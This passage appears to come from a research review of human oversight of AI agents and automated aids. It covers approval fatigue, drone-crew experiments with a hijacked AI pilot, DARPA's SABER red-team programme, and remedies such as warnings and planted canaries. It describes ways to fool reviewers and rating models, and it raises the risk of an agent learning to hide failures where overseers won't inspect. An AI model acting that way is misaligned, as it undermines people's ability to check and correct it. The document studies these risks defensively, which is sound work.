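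Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The same is true of a simulated attack that hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. A guard that escalates 88 per cent of routine actions sends the reviewer 44 of them first, so the malicious action is the 45th request and gets through 40 per cent of the time, the rate the formula gives. A guard that escalates 26 per cent sends only about 13, so the reviewer is still fresh and the attack fails unless the attacker adds enough routine actions to tire the reviewer.

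The formula ignores that real reviewers take breaks and recover, and that they make mistakes even when fresh. Some respond to overload by refusing everything, which lets no danger through but makes the agent useless. The Berlin students also became more careful as they tired, although they handled a fault every few minutes rather than hundreds of requests. The general idea still holds, because attention is finite and a guard that interrupts people for nothing wastes it, but the numbers are not reliable. As far as Turan knows, fitting the curve to real reviewers would be the first such measurement for people who review agents' actions.

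### What companies report about approvals

In 2026, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity each told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness because users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve them without looking. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit the habit of approving without looking, by tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

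Anthropic has also found that experienced users of its agents let them act without individual approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. The first finding alone could reflect habituation, while both together could equally mean that people have moved from approving each step to watching the whole job and stepping in when something looks wrong. Neither rate measures how many harmful actions people caught, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. People who disliked the agents may also have stopped using them, which would leave more trusting people among the experienced users.

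Product designers have already moved away from asking users to approve every action. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Researchers, companies and government institutes at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 similarly concluded that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions. They recommended that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. They can then loosen approval requirements for an agent that proves reliable.

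The argument for this arrangement is that it directs attention to where a mistake would do the most harm. That argument rests more on experience and expert judgement than on experiments, and companies that sell agents also profit from fewer interruptions. Letting agents earn autonomy carries a particular risk under attack, because a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how an agent will handle cases chosen by an adversary. People may trust that record anyway, as the West Point cadets trusted advisers described as well tested.

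The arrangement also needs someone to decide which actions are risky, and Turan's three simulated reviewers did not agree on that. A red team should therefore attack the rule that sorts actions by risk as well as the reviewer. If the rule classifies a harmful action as routine, no reviewer will see it, even a well-rested one.

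## What happens to whole crews in simulators and military exercises?

Most participants in the experiments so far worked alone at a screen. Many operators work in crews, where a colleague may catch what one person misses or may assume someone else has already checked. The most detailed evidence on crews comes from three experiments at Arizona State University, in which teams of three flew a simulated drone and the pilot was either a machine or a person the others believed was a machine. Military exercises use real equipment and serving soldiers, but their published measures mostly concern the machines.

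### A crew with a machine at the controls

The simulator imitates the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator drone, and a crew of three uses it to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot the altitude and speed limits for each point on it. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees an altitude and speed with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough. They communicate only by typed messages. Each has information that the others need, so nobody can do the job alone.

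*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises all three experiments. The earliest tested how people behave when they wrongly believe their pilot is a machine. Twenty teams of three each flew five 40-minute missions. In half of the teams, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that a computer program was flying the drone, but the pilot was another participant sitting out of sight. These teams liked their pilot more than the other teams did, found the work less demanding and offered the pilot more suggestions. But they planned less and handled their targets less efficiently. The pilots in both groups were participants writing ordinary English, so the differences presumably came from what the other two believed.

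In any Wizard-of-Oz test, a crew that thinks it has an AI teammate may work differently even before the AI makes a mistake. To measure how a hijacked AI affects a crew, testers therefore need a baseline run in which the same supposed AI behaves normally.

The next experiment used a real AI pilot built with ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought. According to Cooke's 2019 talk *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?*, it contained 2,459 rules and almost 58,000 items of memory. Ten teams flew with this program, ten with a student pilot, and ten with an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right moment. The AI and student teams earned similar mission scores and dealt with a similar number of planned problems. The experimenter's teams beat both. The AI teams were also the slowest at photographing targets, and they got slower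 over time.

The AI pilot could ask for the information it needed, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed. The people around it changed too, asking for information more than they volunteered it, whereas the all-human teams did the reverse. The researchers call this *entrainment*, meaning that one member changes how the others communicate. An attacker who controls the AI might therefore damage communication between the people as well as the AI's own work. The effect can also be good, since one well-organised pilot in the experimenter's teams improved the coordination of two strangers.

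### Nineteen planned failures

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes the third experiment, which deliberately introduced failures. In it, 44 students worked in 22 pairs as navigators and photographers, while an experimenter in another room played the pilot and imitated the AI's limited vocabulary. Each pair flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions of about seven hours, one or two weeks apart. The researchers left two pairs out of some analyses because their scores contradicted each other, which may be why the 2019 summary counts 20 teams.

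Nothing went wrong in the opening mission. Each of the other nine included one display failure and one failure by the pilot. The attack came once, in the last ten minutes of the final mission. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, describe the failures in detail:

| Problem | What happened | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost display | The photographer lost the target data for five minutes, or the pilot lost the altitude and speed settings for seven | Get the missing figures from a colleague and take a good photograph in time |
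| Failing pilot | The pilot kept asking for the same information, misread the altitude or speed, or left a target before the photographer had finished | Notice the problem, then resend the information or send the pilot back |
| Hijacked pilot | The pilot flew towards a forbidden enemy area and denied it | Notice, and warn an intelligence officer by message |

Teams overcame 65 per cent of the display failures and 64 per cent of the pilot's failures, but only nine of the 22 teams (41 per cent) overcame the hijack, which happened once per team. McNeese and colleagues describe all three figures as shares of teams, but 14 of 22 teams would be 64 per cent and 15 would be 68, so the 65 per cent is presumably an average over the nine display failures. With so few teams, a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent would fit the hijack result.

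In one respect, the researchers made the attack easier to catch than a real one. During training, they showed the navigators the forbidden location and told them whom to alert if the drone headed there. But the attack came at least a week and nine missions later, after the navigators had dealt with 18 other problems, so some may have mistaken the off-course drone for another malfunction. The experiment supports RAND's and Kunertova's concern that a crew may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, though it does not show how many teams made that mistake.

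The hijack came at the end of a seven-hour day, in a mission with more targets than usual. No team faced it in an ordinary mission or early in a session, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effects of workload and fatigue. The criteria for success also differed. Overcoming the other failures meant getting a good photograph, which a crew could have done by persistence, but overcoming the hijack meant sending a warning, which required suspicion. The gap between 64 and 41 per cent is therefore a weak measure of how much harder an attack is to handle than a fault.

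No team also flew with a pilot they knew was human who lied about the course, and people might miss that lie just as often. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors followed wrong advice about as often whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. The drone crews may likewise have been responding to the pilot as a confident colleague rather than as a machine.

### Practice helped with broken screens but not with a broken pilot

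In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2019), Demir, McNeese and colleagues found that teams became better at overcoming display failures and worse at overcoming failures by the pilot as the missions went on. The teams also made better progress towards their targets during display failures. The researchers offer three explanations. A blank screen is obvious to the person looking at it, who then asks a colleague for the missing figures. Odd behaviour by the pilot is harder to diagnose, so the crew takes longer to respond. The crew may also trust the pilot too much and their own judgement too little, and let the problem continue.

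The trust ratings fit the third explanation poorly. The navigators and photographers rated their trust in the pilot after the fourth and tenth missions, and the average fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. If excessive trust had made the crews passive, they should have caught more of the pilot's failures as trust fell, but they caught fewer. This objection is weaker because the second rating came after the hijack. Part of the fall may be a reaction to the attack, and the crews may still have trusted the pilot while they were missing its earlier mistakes.

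Another possibility is that the crews got used to the pilot's limitations. A pilot who often asks for the same thing twice seems normal after six missions, and a crew that expects little from the pilot may not notice when something is seriously wrong. The experiment did not test this. Testers could do so by giving half of the crews a pilot who makes no mistakes until the hijack and the other half a pilot who makes many, then comparing how many crews in each group raise the alarm.

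### What the better crews did

McNeese and colleagues statistically grouped 20 of the teams by mission score, photography score and number of failures overcome, which produced six strong teams, eight average ones and six weak ones. According to Cooke, observers rated the strong teams higher on how they worked together. The strong and weak teams both reported a higher workload than the average ones. An exercise director therefore could not tell from a workload score alone whether a crew was working hard because it was handling the problem well or because it was struggling.

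The weak teams' trust was lower in several respects. Their members were less willing than members of average teams to tell the pilot about their own mistakes, and less willing than members of strong teams to admit mistakes to each other. McNeese and colleagues leave open whether distrust made these teams perform badly or bad results made them distrustful. The result about trust between the humans is more interesting for a red team, because a photographer who hides mistakes from the navigator is also unlikely to write "I think the pilot is lying" on weak evidence.

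The researchers compared how one strong and one weak team communicated during the final mission. The strong team sent more messages during every failure and overcame all the failures, including the hijack. The weak team talked a lot when a display failed and solved that problem. When the pilot failed, the weak team's navigator sent no messages. During the hijack, that team's photographer either did not realise what was happening or did not see what the others needed. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) also compares two teams and describes the better one as more flexible in its messages and overall behaviour.

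The researchers measured flexibility by recording who sent a message in each minute and calculating what share of the pattern consisted of repeated sequences, from 0 per cent (no repetition) to 100 per cent (perfect repetition). The strong team scored 48 per cent and the weak team 54. That difference is small, and the 2019 summary confusingly describes the strong team as the more rigid one. The experiment with the real AI pilot gives clearer support for moderate flexibility. Teams with the AI were rigid, teams with a student pilot were erratic, and teams with the experimenter fell in between and performed best.

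A crew needs enough routine for people to know who will send what, but must also be able to depart from it when it stops working. Two teams are far too few to establish this for hijacks, but an exercise director can still use the idea by checking who goes quiet. In a dispatch room, someone who normally calls out addresses but stops during a surge may be overloaded, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong.

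### Measuring how quickly a crew adapts

Whether a crew overcame a failure is a yes-or-no result, which gives little information when an exercise has only a few crews. Grimm and colleagues wanted a measure they could follow second by second. They treat a crew as resilient if it changes how it works soon after something goes wrong and then settles down again.

They started with 39 signals from the simulator: nine message channels, nine readings from the aircraft and 21 controls. At each second, the combination of all these signals is the state of the whole system. They then calculated how varied the states were within a moving two-minute window, using *entropy*:

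entropy = −Σ *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the window that the system spends in state *n*. If the system stays in one state for the whole two minutes, the entropy is 0. Suppose the message channels are silent for 60 seconds, the pilot writes to the navigator for 30 and the navigator writes back for 30. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.5. Grimm and colleagues interpreted a rise in entropy as the crew reorganising its work. They also measured how novel the reorganisation was by forecasting the entropy 20 seconds ahead from similar moments earlier in the run and measuring the forecast error.

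Three durations describe a crew's response to a failure. The *initial* time is how long the entropy takes to leave its normal range, the *peak* time is how long it takes to reach its most extreme value, and the *end* time is how long it takes until it is outside the range for the last time. Suppose a display fails for seven minutes. One crew's entropy might leave the range after 40 seconds, peak after 90 and return for good after 200. Another crew's might reach the same points after 150, 260 and 400 seconds. On this measure, the first crew is more resilient because its times are shorter.

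The measure does not show whether the change helped. Grimm and colleagues calculate the normal range from the failure period itself so that every crew gets all three times, even one that never understood the problem. They also count only who wrote to whom, so a navigator who asks "are you sure?" looks the same as one who asks about the next target.

They therefore compared these times with results. Crews started each target with 1,000 points and lost one for each second they spent within range of it, and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. Grimm and colleagues subtracted a crew's score on the target with the failure from its score on the next target. In one example, a crew scored 938 during a pilot failure and 974 on the next target, a difference of 36. Another scored 622 and then 935, a difference of 313. The second crew recovered well, but the first hardly needed to, so a larger difference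 does not mean a better crew. A crew that did badly on both targets would also have a small difference.

The scores on both targets are needed to tell these crews apart. Across this experiment and a later one with 30 teams, Grimm and colleagues classified each team by its most frequent pattern:

| During the failure | On the next target | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 29 |
| Poor | Good | 9 |
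| Poor | Poor | 19 |
| Good | Poor | 0 |

The counts add up to 57 although only 52 teams took part, perhaps because some teams had two equally common patterns. Even so, a crew that did badly during a failure was about twice as likely to keep doing badly as to recover by the next target. This gives the dispatch centre a reason to keep scoring calls for a few minutes after an attack ends.

During the pilot's failures, crews that reorganised faster, with aircraft readings that changed and settled sooner, also photographed the target more efficiently. The correlations were about −0.33, so timing explained roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. The pattern was weaker and less consistent for display failures, where Cooke reported that successful crews took longer to reach their peak of message activity. That would make sense if crews deal with a blank screen by asking colleagues for figures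 until it comes back.

Some of these correlations are probably due to chance. Grimm and colleagues tested 192 in the 22-team experiment, and 32 passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, where chance alone would produce about ten. They therefore concentrated on the larger ones. They also counted repeated failures by the same team as separate cases. A team's results are linked, as a dispatch crew's are, so this makes the findings look more certain than they are.

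All the crews reorganised more during failures than in routine flying, and the strong and weak teams did so by about the same amount. Any difference lies in how soon the change comes and whether it deals with the right problem.

The 30-team experiment also gave each crew some harder problems. In one, the screens went dark one by one over five and a half minutes, and the crew had to pass on the vital figures before the next screen failed. In another, the photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot while the pilot's messages still got through. The pilot therefore had no reason to suspect a fault, and the photographer had to send everything through the navigator. Some crews had received special training beforehand, which the next section covers.

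This experiment also ended with the hijack. The crews that beat it tended to have reorganised sooner, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.47 for the whole system. This result is stronger than the one for the pilot's ordinary failures, but it rests on one attack per team. It is also unclear whether crews caught the hijack because they adapted quickly, or whether their messages changed quickly because somebody had already noticed the drone was off course.

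### SABER and the battlefield

The students in Arizona were not trained drone crews, and an experimenter had scripted the attack on them. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to bring real attackers and real military systems together. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) describes a 24-month effort to build a model red team for military AI and test it in repeated exercises.

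SABER's main idea is that attackers should combine methods. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to companies, programme manager Bastian (2025) argued that nobody had yet joined physical attacks, attacks on AI models, cyberattacks and electronic warfare into a single chain. An attacker might break into a camera's software to corrupt its pictures, or place a printed pattern where the camera will see it. Bastian lists eight points of attack, from the surroundings in which a military collects its training data to the model running on the vehicle.

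The programme counts only attacks that make the AI itself go wrong, so jamming that feeds the model bad data is in scope, but jamming that only cuts a radio link is not. The red team must also deal with vehicles that carry several kinds of sensor, the protection that Zhang and colleagues recommended. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the exercises will vary how much the attackers know about the system and how easy their attacks are to notice.

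There are two exercises, each lasting nine months and including four experiments of about a week. In one, a ground vehicle drives itself across country to a destination, and the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, a drone tries to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission. The red team's score combines the damage it does with the time and money it spends:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*P × *P* + *θ*T × *T* + *θ*C × *C*)

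*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. If the weights are equal, an attack halves the vehicle's average speed, and *T* and *C* are both 0.5, then *R* is 2. If a better attack cuts the speed to a quarter of normal, *P* falls to 0.25 and *R* rises to 2.4, which is the 20 per cent improvement DARPA requires of the third experiment in each exercise.

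The red team could earn the same 2.4 by halving its preparation time, without slowing the vehicle any further. Rewarding faster preparation is reasonable if the aim is to build a quick and cheap red team. A commander who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is should look at *P* and ignore *R*.

Bastian's slides also list the drone's failure rate as the measure under attack and its success rate as the measure without one. Taken literally, this would give the red team a lower score for a more damaging attack. If the drone normally succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an attack that makes it fail 40 per cent of the time gives a *P* of 0.5, and one that makes it fail 80 per cent of the time gives a *P* of 1. Bastian defines the measure elsewhere as the system's performance under attack, so the programme presumably uses the success rate in both places.

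### Where SABER's operators come in

SABER tests the operators only in part. When a company asked whether the two systems decide everything themselves or whether a person is involved, DARPA replied that it would judge the red team by how much it degraded the system and the decisions of a person "on-the-loop", meaning someone who supervises the machine and can step in. But neither of the main measures separates the human's contribution from the machine's.

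Scoring the attack by average speed could give misleading results. Suppose the red team fools the vehicle into treating a ditch as flat ground, and the supervisor sees the danger and stops it. The joint system has worked, but the average speed drops, so the red team's score goes up. If the supervisor notices nothing and the vehicle happens to get across, the speed does not drop and the attack seems to have failed. Bastian's notes on the ground vehicle list safety among the things the attack may affect, but the main measure is speed. Recording every intervention, and whether it was justified, would fix this with little extra work. The test team could then calculate *c*, the share of the AI's errors that the supervisor corrects, and *h*, the share of its right decisions that the supervisor overturns.

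The operator can do even less in the drone exercise. The drone has AI so that it can finish its mission when an enemy jams the link to its operator. An attacker who cuts that link first has removed the operator before starting to mislead the AI, just as the red team first removed the harbour officer's beacon receiver. Vigilance at the ground station would not help after that, so the crew's useful decisions all come earlier, when it chooses the mission and sets limits on what the drone may do alone.

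DARPA expected the programme to start in November 2025. On that schedule, the drone exercise will not finish until 2027. The public may learn little from either exercise, because much of the work is secret and the researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. DARPA will share the red team's findings with the teams that supply the vehicles, but fixing the weaknesses is not part of the programme.

### Three minutes to approve a target

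SABER excludes generative AI, which armies already use in their exercises. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations, soldiers used Maven, a Palantir system that sorts battlefield data and suggests priorities, including targets. Operators questioned it in plain English through Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). An American officer, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero, said one decision in the exercise took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire.

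That is a large gain in speed, but it is based on one decision and one officer's estimate of how long such decisions used to take. Nobody ran the same problem the old way for comparison. The figure also does not show whether the target was the right one or how much of the three minutes the person spent checking it. A three-minute process leaves no time to check the original images if that takes ten minutes.

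An exercise could measure this directly. The staff could give several headquarters crews the same set of targets, some with a false report planted in the data, and let only half of the crews use the AI. They would record how long each crew took and how many false targets it approved. Repeating the set with a minimum checking time would show how much speed the crews would have to give up to catch the planted reports.

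## Which remedies work when they are retested?

A headquarters or dispatch centre could try many remedies, such as a minimum checking time. To find out whether a remedy works, testers have to apply it, give people wrong AI advice again, and compare them with people who went without the remedy. Researchers have tested several warnings, displays and training methods this way, with mixed results, but they have tested few changes to how the work is organised. None of the experiments below included a red team that knew about the remedy and looked for a way round it, so even the good results are better evidence that a remedy works against AI faults than that it works against attackers.

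### Warnings

The easiest remedy to apply is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants played doctors and classified tissue images as healthy or diseased by judging which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images and was wrong on all ten images of one type. Participants then classified another 25 images without it. The table gives the share of images of that type that they got wrong.

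| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Wrong, AI on | Wrong, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No warning | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
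| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, stating the error rate helped, though the difference from no warning was clear only in the later part of the AI phase. Results for the equivalent statement about correct recommendations fell between those two conditions and did not differ reliably from either. The general warning cut errors by more than 40 per cent in the second experiment but barely reduced them in the third while the AI was on. There, warned participants made eight times as many errors as people who had no AI, on a task that people find easy.

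The warning may help more after the AI is turned off. At that point in the third experiment, warned participants did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants still repeated its mistake. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Warnings can also make people distrust a sound system. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people trusted a fair model less after reading that it might be biased. A general warning also doesn't help a dispatcher decide which rankings to doubt.

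### A traffic light from three other models

After their 2025 trial, in which wrong recommendations lowered AI-trained physicians' scores by 14 points, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning tied to each case. According to the new trial's registration, doctors needed at least ten hours of training in using a language model to take part. Seventy-two doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

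Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the group with the extra cues 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop that errors caused in the earlier trial. The newer trial used a later version of ChatGPT and had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much of that drop the cues reversed. The average over all six cases also doesn't separate gains from rejecting bad advice from gains from accepting good advice with more confidence. Doctors saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so either might have produced most of the gain.

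The light depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. In an invented example, three models each rate a recommendation 20 out of 100 if they detect its error and 90 if they miss it, and the light turns green at an average of 70. The average is 43 if one model misses the error and 67 if two do, so the light turns green only if all three miss it. If each model independently misses one error in ten, all three will miss the same error about once in a thousand errors.

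An attacker would try to make the raters miss the same errors. The researchers planted their errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three raters presumably judged them against an unaltered patient case. A forged laboratory result in the patient's notes would mislead ChatGPT and all three raters. Using models from different makers gives limited protection, because attackers can develop an altered input on one model and use it on another.

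A green light on a wrong answer may be worse than no light. Suppose doctors catch half of the errors without a light, 70 per cent when it is red and 30 per cent when it is green. The light then helps only if it is red for more than half of the errors. If an attacker makes it red for only one error in ten, doctors catch 34 per cent. In the dispatch centre, three more models reading the same transcript would all depend on the same lying caller. A light based on something the caller doesn't control, such as the phone's location, would be harder to manipulate. The retest should corrupt the case as well as the recommendation, and record how often the light stays green.

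### Practice with an aid that fails

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Experiments in Berlin support a narrower conclusion, because they distinguish people who have only heard that an aid can fail from people who have seen it fail.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the simulated life-support system from the experiment with sleepy students. They told all 23 participants that the aid might fail. For about half of them, it also stayed silent about two of the ten faults in practice. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent about the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in practice. When the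 aid next stayed silent, three faults later, the two groups missed the fault at similar rates (22 and 18 per cent), so experiencing one failure during the test had much the same effect on the first group as practice had on the second.

For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, and practice with silent failures made no difference. In a related experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed and keep trusting the rest. That is sensible when faults are random, but a red team that finds out which failures a crew has practised can choose a different one.

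The benefit of having seen an aid fail can last for at least a couple of hours. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had 88 students work with an automated diagnostic aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For half of the students, it had also been wrong at the start. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. It made no significant difference whether five or twenty correct diagnoses came just before the final error. Among students who had seen the early error, stated trust slowly recovered over the twenty correct diagnoses, but they still opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and did not take significantly longer.

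More checking would not have prevented all of these errors, because five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Forcing a dispatcher to open the transcript would not help with this, but asking her to type in what the caller said might.

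### Coaching a drone crew

The 30-team drone experiment whose timing measures Grimm and colleagues analysed also compared three kinds of training. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, gave ten teams ordinary training and gave each of two alternatives to ten more. All the teams then flew five missions with a pilot they believed was a machine.

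In *coordination training*, the supposed AI pilot set an example during the practice mission by sending or requesting the information for each target after 20 seconds instead of 60. In *calibration training*, researchers told crews that the pilot was "still in development", made mistakes and required them to be persistent. During practice it was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the crew to resend the message.

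Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with broken displays and calibration training to help with a failing pilot. Coordinated teams overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control teams (p = 0.024) and photographed targets more efficiently, but did no better with broken displays. The researchers suggest that the coaching had taught teams a single routine, whereas a broken display required them to improvise, for example by sending messages through a third person. Calibrated teams did not perform significantly better than the control teams on either kind of failure.

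Crews who received calibration training agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" about as much after the fifth mission as after the first, while the other crews' trust was lower. But the fifth mission included the hijack, after which well-calibrated trust should have fallen. The training might even help an attacker by teaching crews to treat odd behaviour as a malfunction they can fix by asking again. The longer trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups, so the effect on trust may be narrow.

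The researchers analysed the hijack together with two other pilot failures, so the result does not show that coaching helps against attacks in particular. It supports a modest change that a dispatch centre could easily copy. In practice sessions, one person (or the aid) would volunteer each address and priority early, and the staff would then test whether the rest of the crew kept up the habit without that person or the aid.

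### Changes to the work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. They propose a long list of changes for developers and employers, and recommend using several together. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and the evidence for the proposed changes is very uneven.

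Researchers have already tested one remedy, making people answer before they see the AI's advice, with a flawed AI and under time pressure. In the alien experiment, hurried players who had to answer first followed fewer flawed suggestions than those who saw the advice straight away, but their rate was about 65 aliens an hour instead of 88. People who have committed to an answer may also turn down good advice, as the dermatologists mostly did. An attacker could exploit the delay by flooding the dispatch centre until a supervisor suspends the answer-first rule.

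Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to ask for approval less often and at better-chosen moments. Turan's simulation supports this only by assuming that reviewers tire. The evidence that good selection saves work is firmer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work but only 29.6 per cent of the second's, or 96 fewer reviews per thousand tasks, probably because the second was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful. If an attacker caused errors that the system was confident about, this kind of selection would miss them.

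Better review screens gave disappointing results when retested. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when reviewing the usual long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

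The case for rotating operators comes from airport security. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets security staff screen X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over that period. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners under high workload began to detect fewer planted threats after ten minutes. The study gives a reason to try rotation with people who supervise AI, but it did not test that. In a dispatch centre, each handover would also create a moment when nobody fully knows the queue, which an attacker could exploit.

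Two other proposals rest mostly on reasoning. One is to keep anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. This would remove a conflict of interest like the one Ren and colleagues found among red-teamers. But it needs more staff, and the 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. The other is to teach overseers to notice when their attention flags. That may be hard, because in a preliminary study of 12 people by Dissanayake and colleagues, users recognised only in retrospect that they had accepted an agent's output without properly evaluating it.

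### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known errors, or *canaries*, into an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. A missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Airports have long done something similar with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) credits the method with raising screeners' attention and motivation, provided they can't recognise the planted images by visual flaws. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial, which may undermine the method.

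At a dispatch centre, the equivalent would be a canary, an invented call that the aid deliberately ranks too low. The software would have to remove it before anyone sent an ambulance, and staff would need to guard against the kind of leak that put test data on NORAD's screens. The calls would also have to vary, because dispatchers who learn the style of the canaries will catch only those, and a real attacker's calls may not resemble them.

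Catching a few canaries is weak evidence that a reviewer is alert. A reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Misses are more informative, but managers may be tempted to use them to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score instead of the purpose behind it.

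The agent may adapt as well. Developers often train models on human approval, and tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals can favour output that discourages checking, and an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. Planted errors, known as canaries, could provide that measure. If a reviewer approved six of the last ten canaries, developers should leave that reviewer's other approvals from the same shift out of the training data.

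## How far do the results carry over to real operations?

A reviewer who knows about canaries expects errors and sees more of them than the agent would make by itself. The same is true of most participants in experiments on AI advice, which is one of several reasons they may behave differently at work. Some of these reasons make people look better in a test than they are on duty, and others make them look worse.

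### Expecting a trick

Both the dispatch crews and the drone navigators in Arizona had some warning before the attack. Such hints probably make crews in tests more likely to notice a hostile AI than crews on an ordinary night. Without the hints, fewer than nine of the 22 drone teams would probably have overcome the hijack.

A crew on the lookout for tricks may also overturn correct rankings, which raises *h*. If the dispatch planners score only the target calls, they will miss this harm and suspicion will look purely beneficial. They can detect the harm by scoring the ordinary calls as well.

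### Errors that hardly ever happen

Researchers make the AI's errors far more common in experiments than they are in real use, so that there are enough to study. In the experiments with radiologists, doctors and nurses, roughly a quarter to a half of the advice was wrong.

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have studied it in tasks such as finding weapons in X-ray images of bags. Searchers who seldom find anything spend less time on each image and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

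The model Woods used explains why it can be reasonable to want stronger evidence before overriding when errors are rare. Suppose wrong rankings look more suspicious to a dispatcher than right ones, by two standard deviations on average, and that suspiciousness follows a bell curve for both kinds. If half of the rankings are wrong and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she should override every ranking above the midpoint between the two averages, and she will catch 84 per cent of the errors. If only 2 per cent are wrong, the same aim requires much stronger evidence, and she will catch 17 per cent. If she thinks a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override, she will catch 98 per cent when half are wrong and 58 per cent when 2 per cent are, with the same sensitivity in all four cases.

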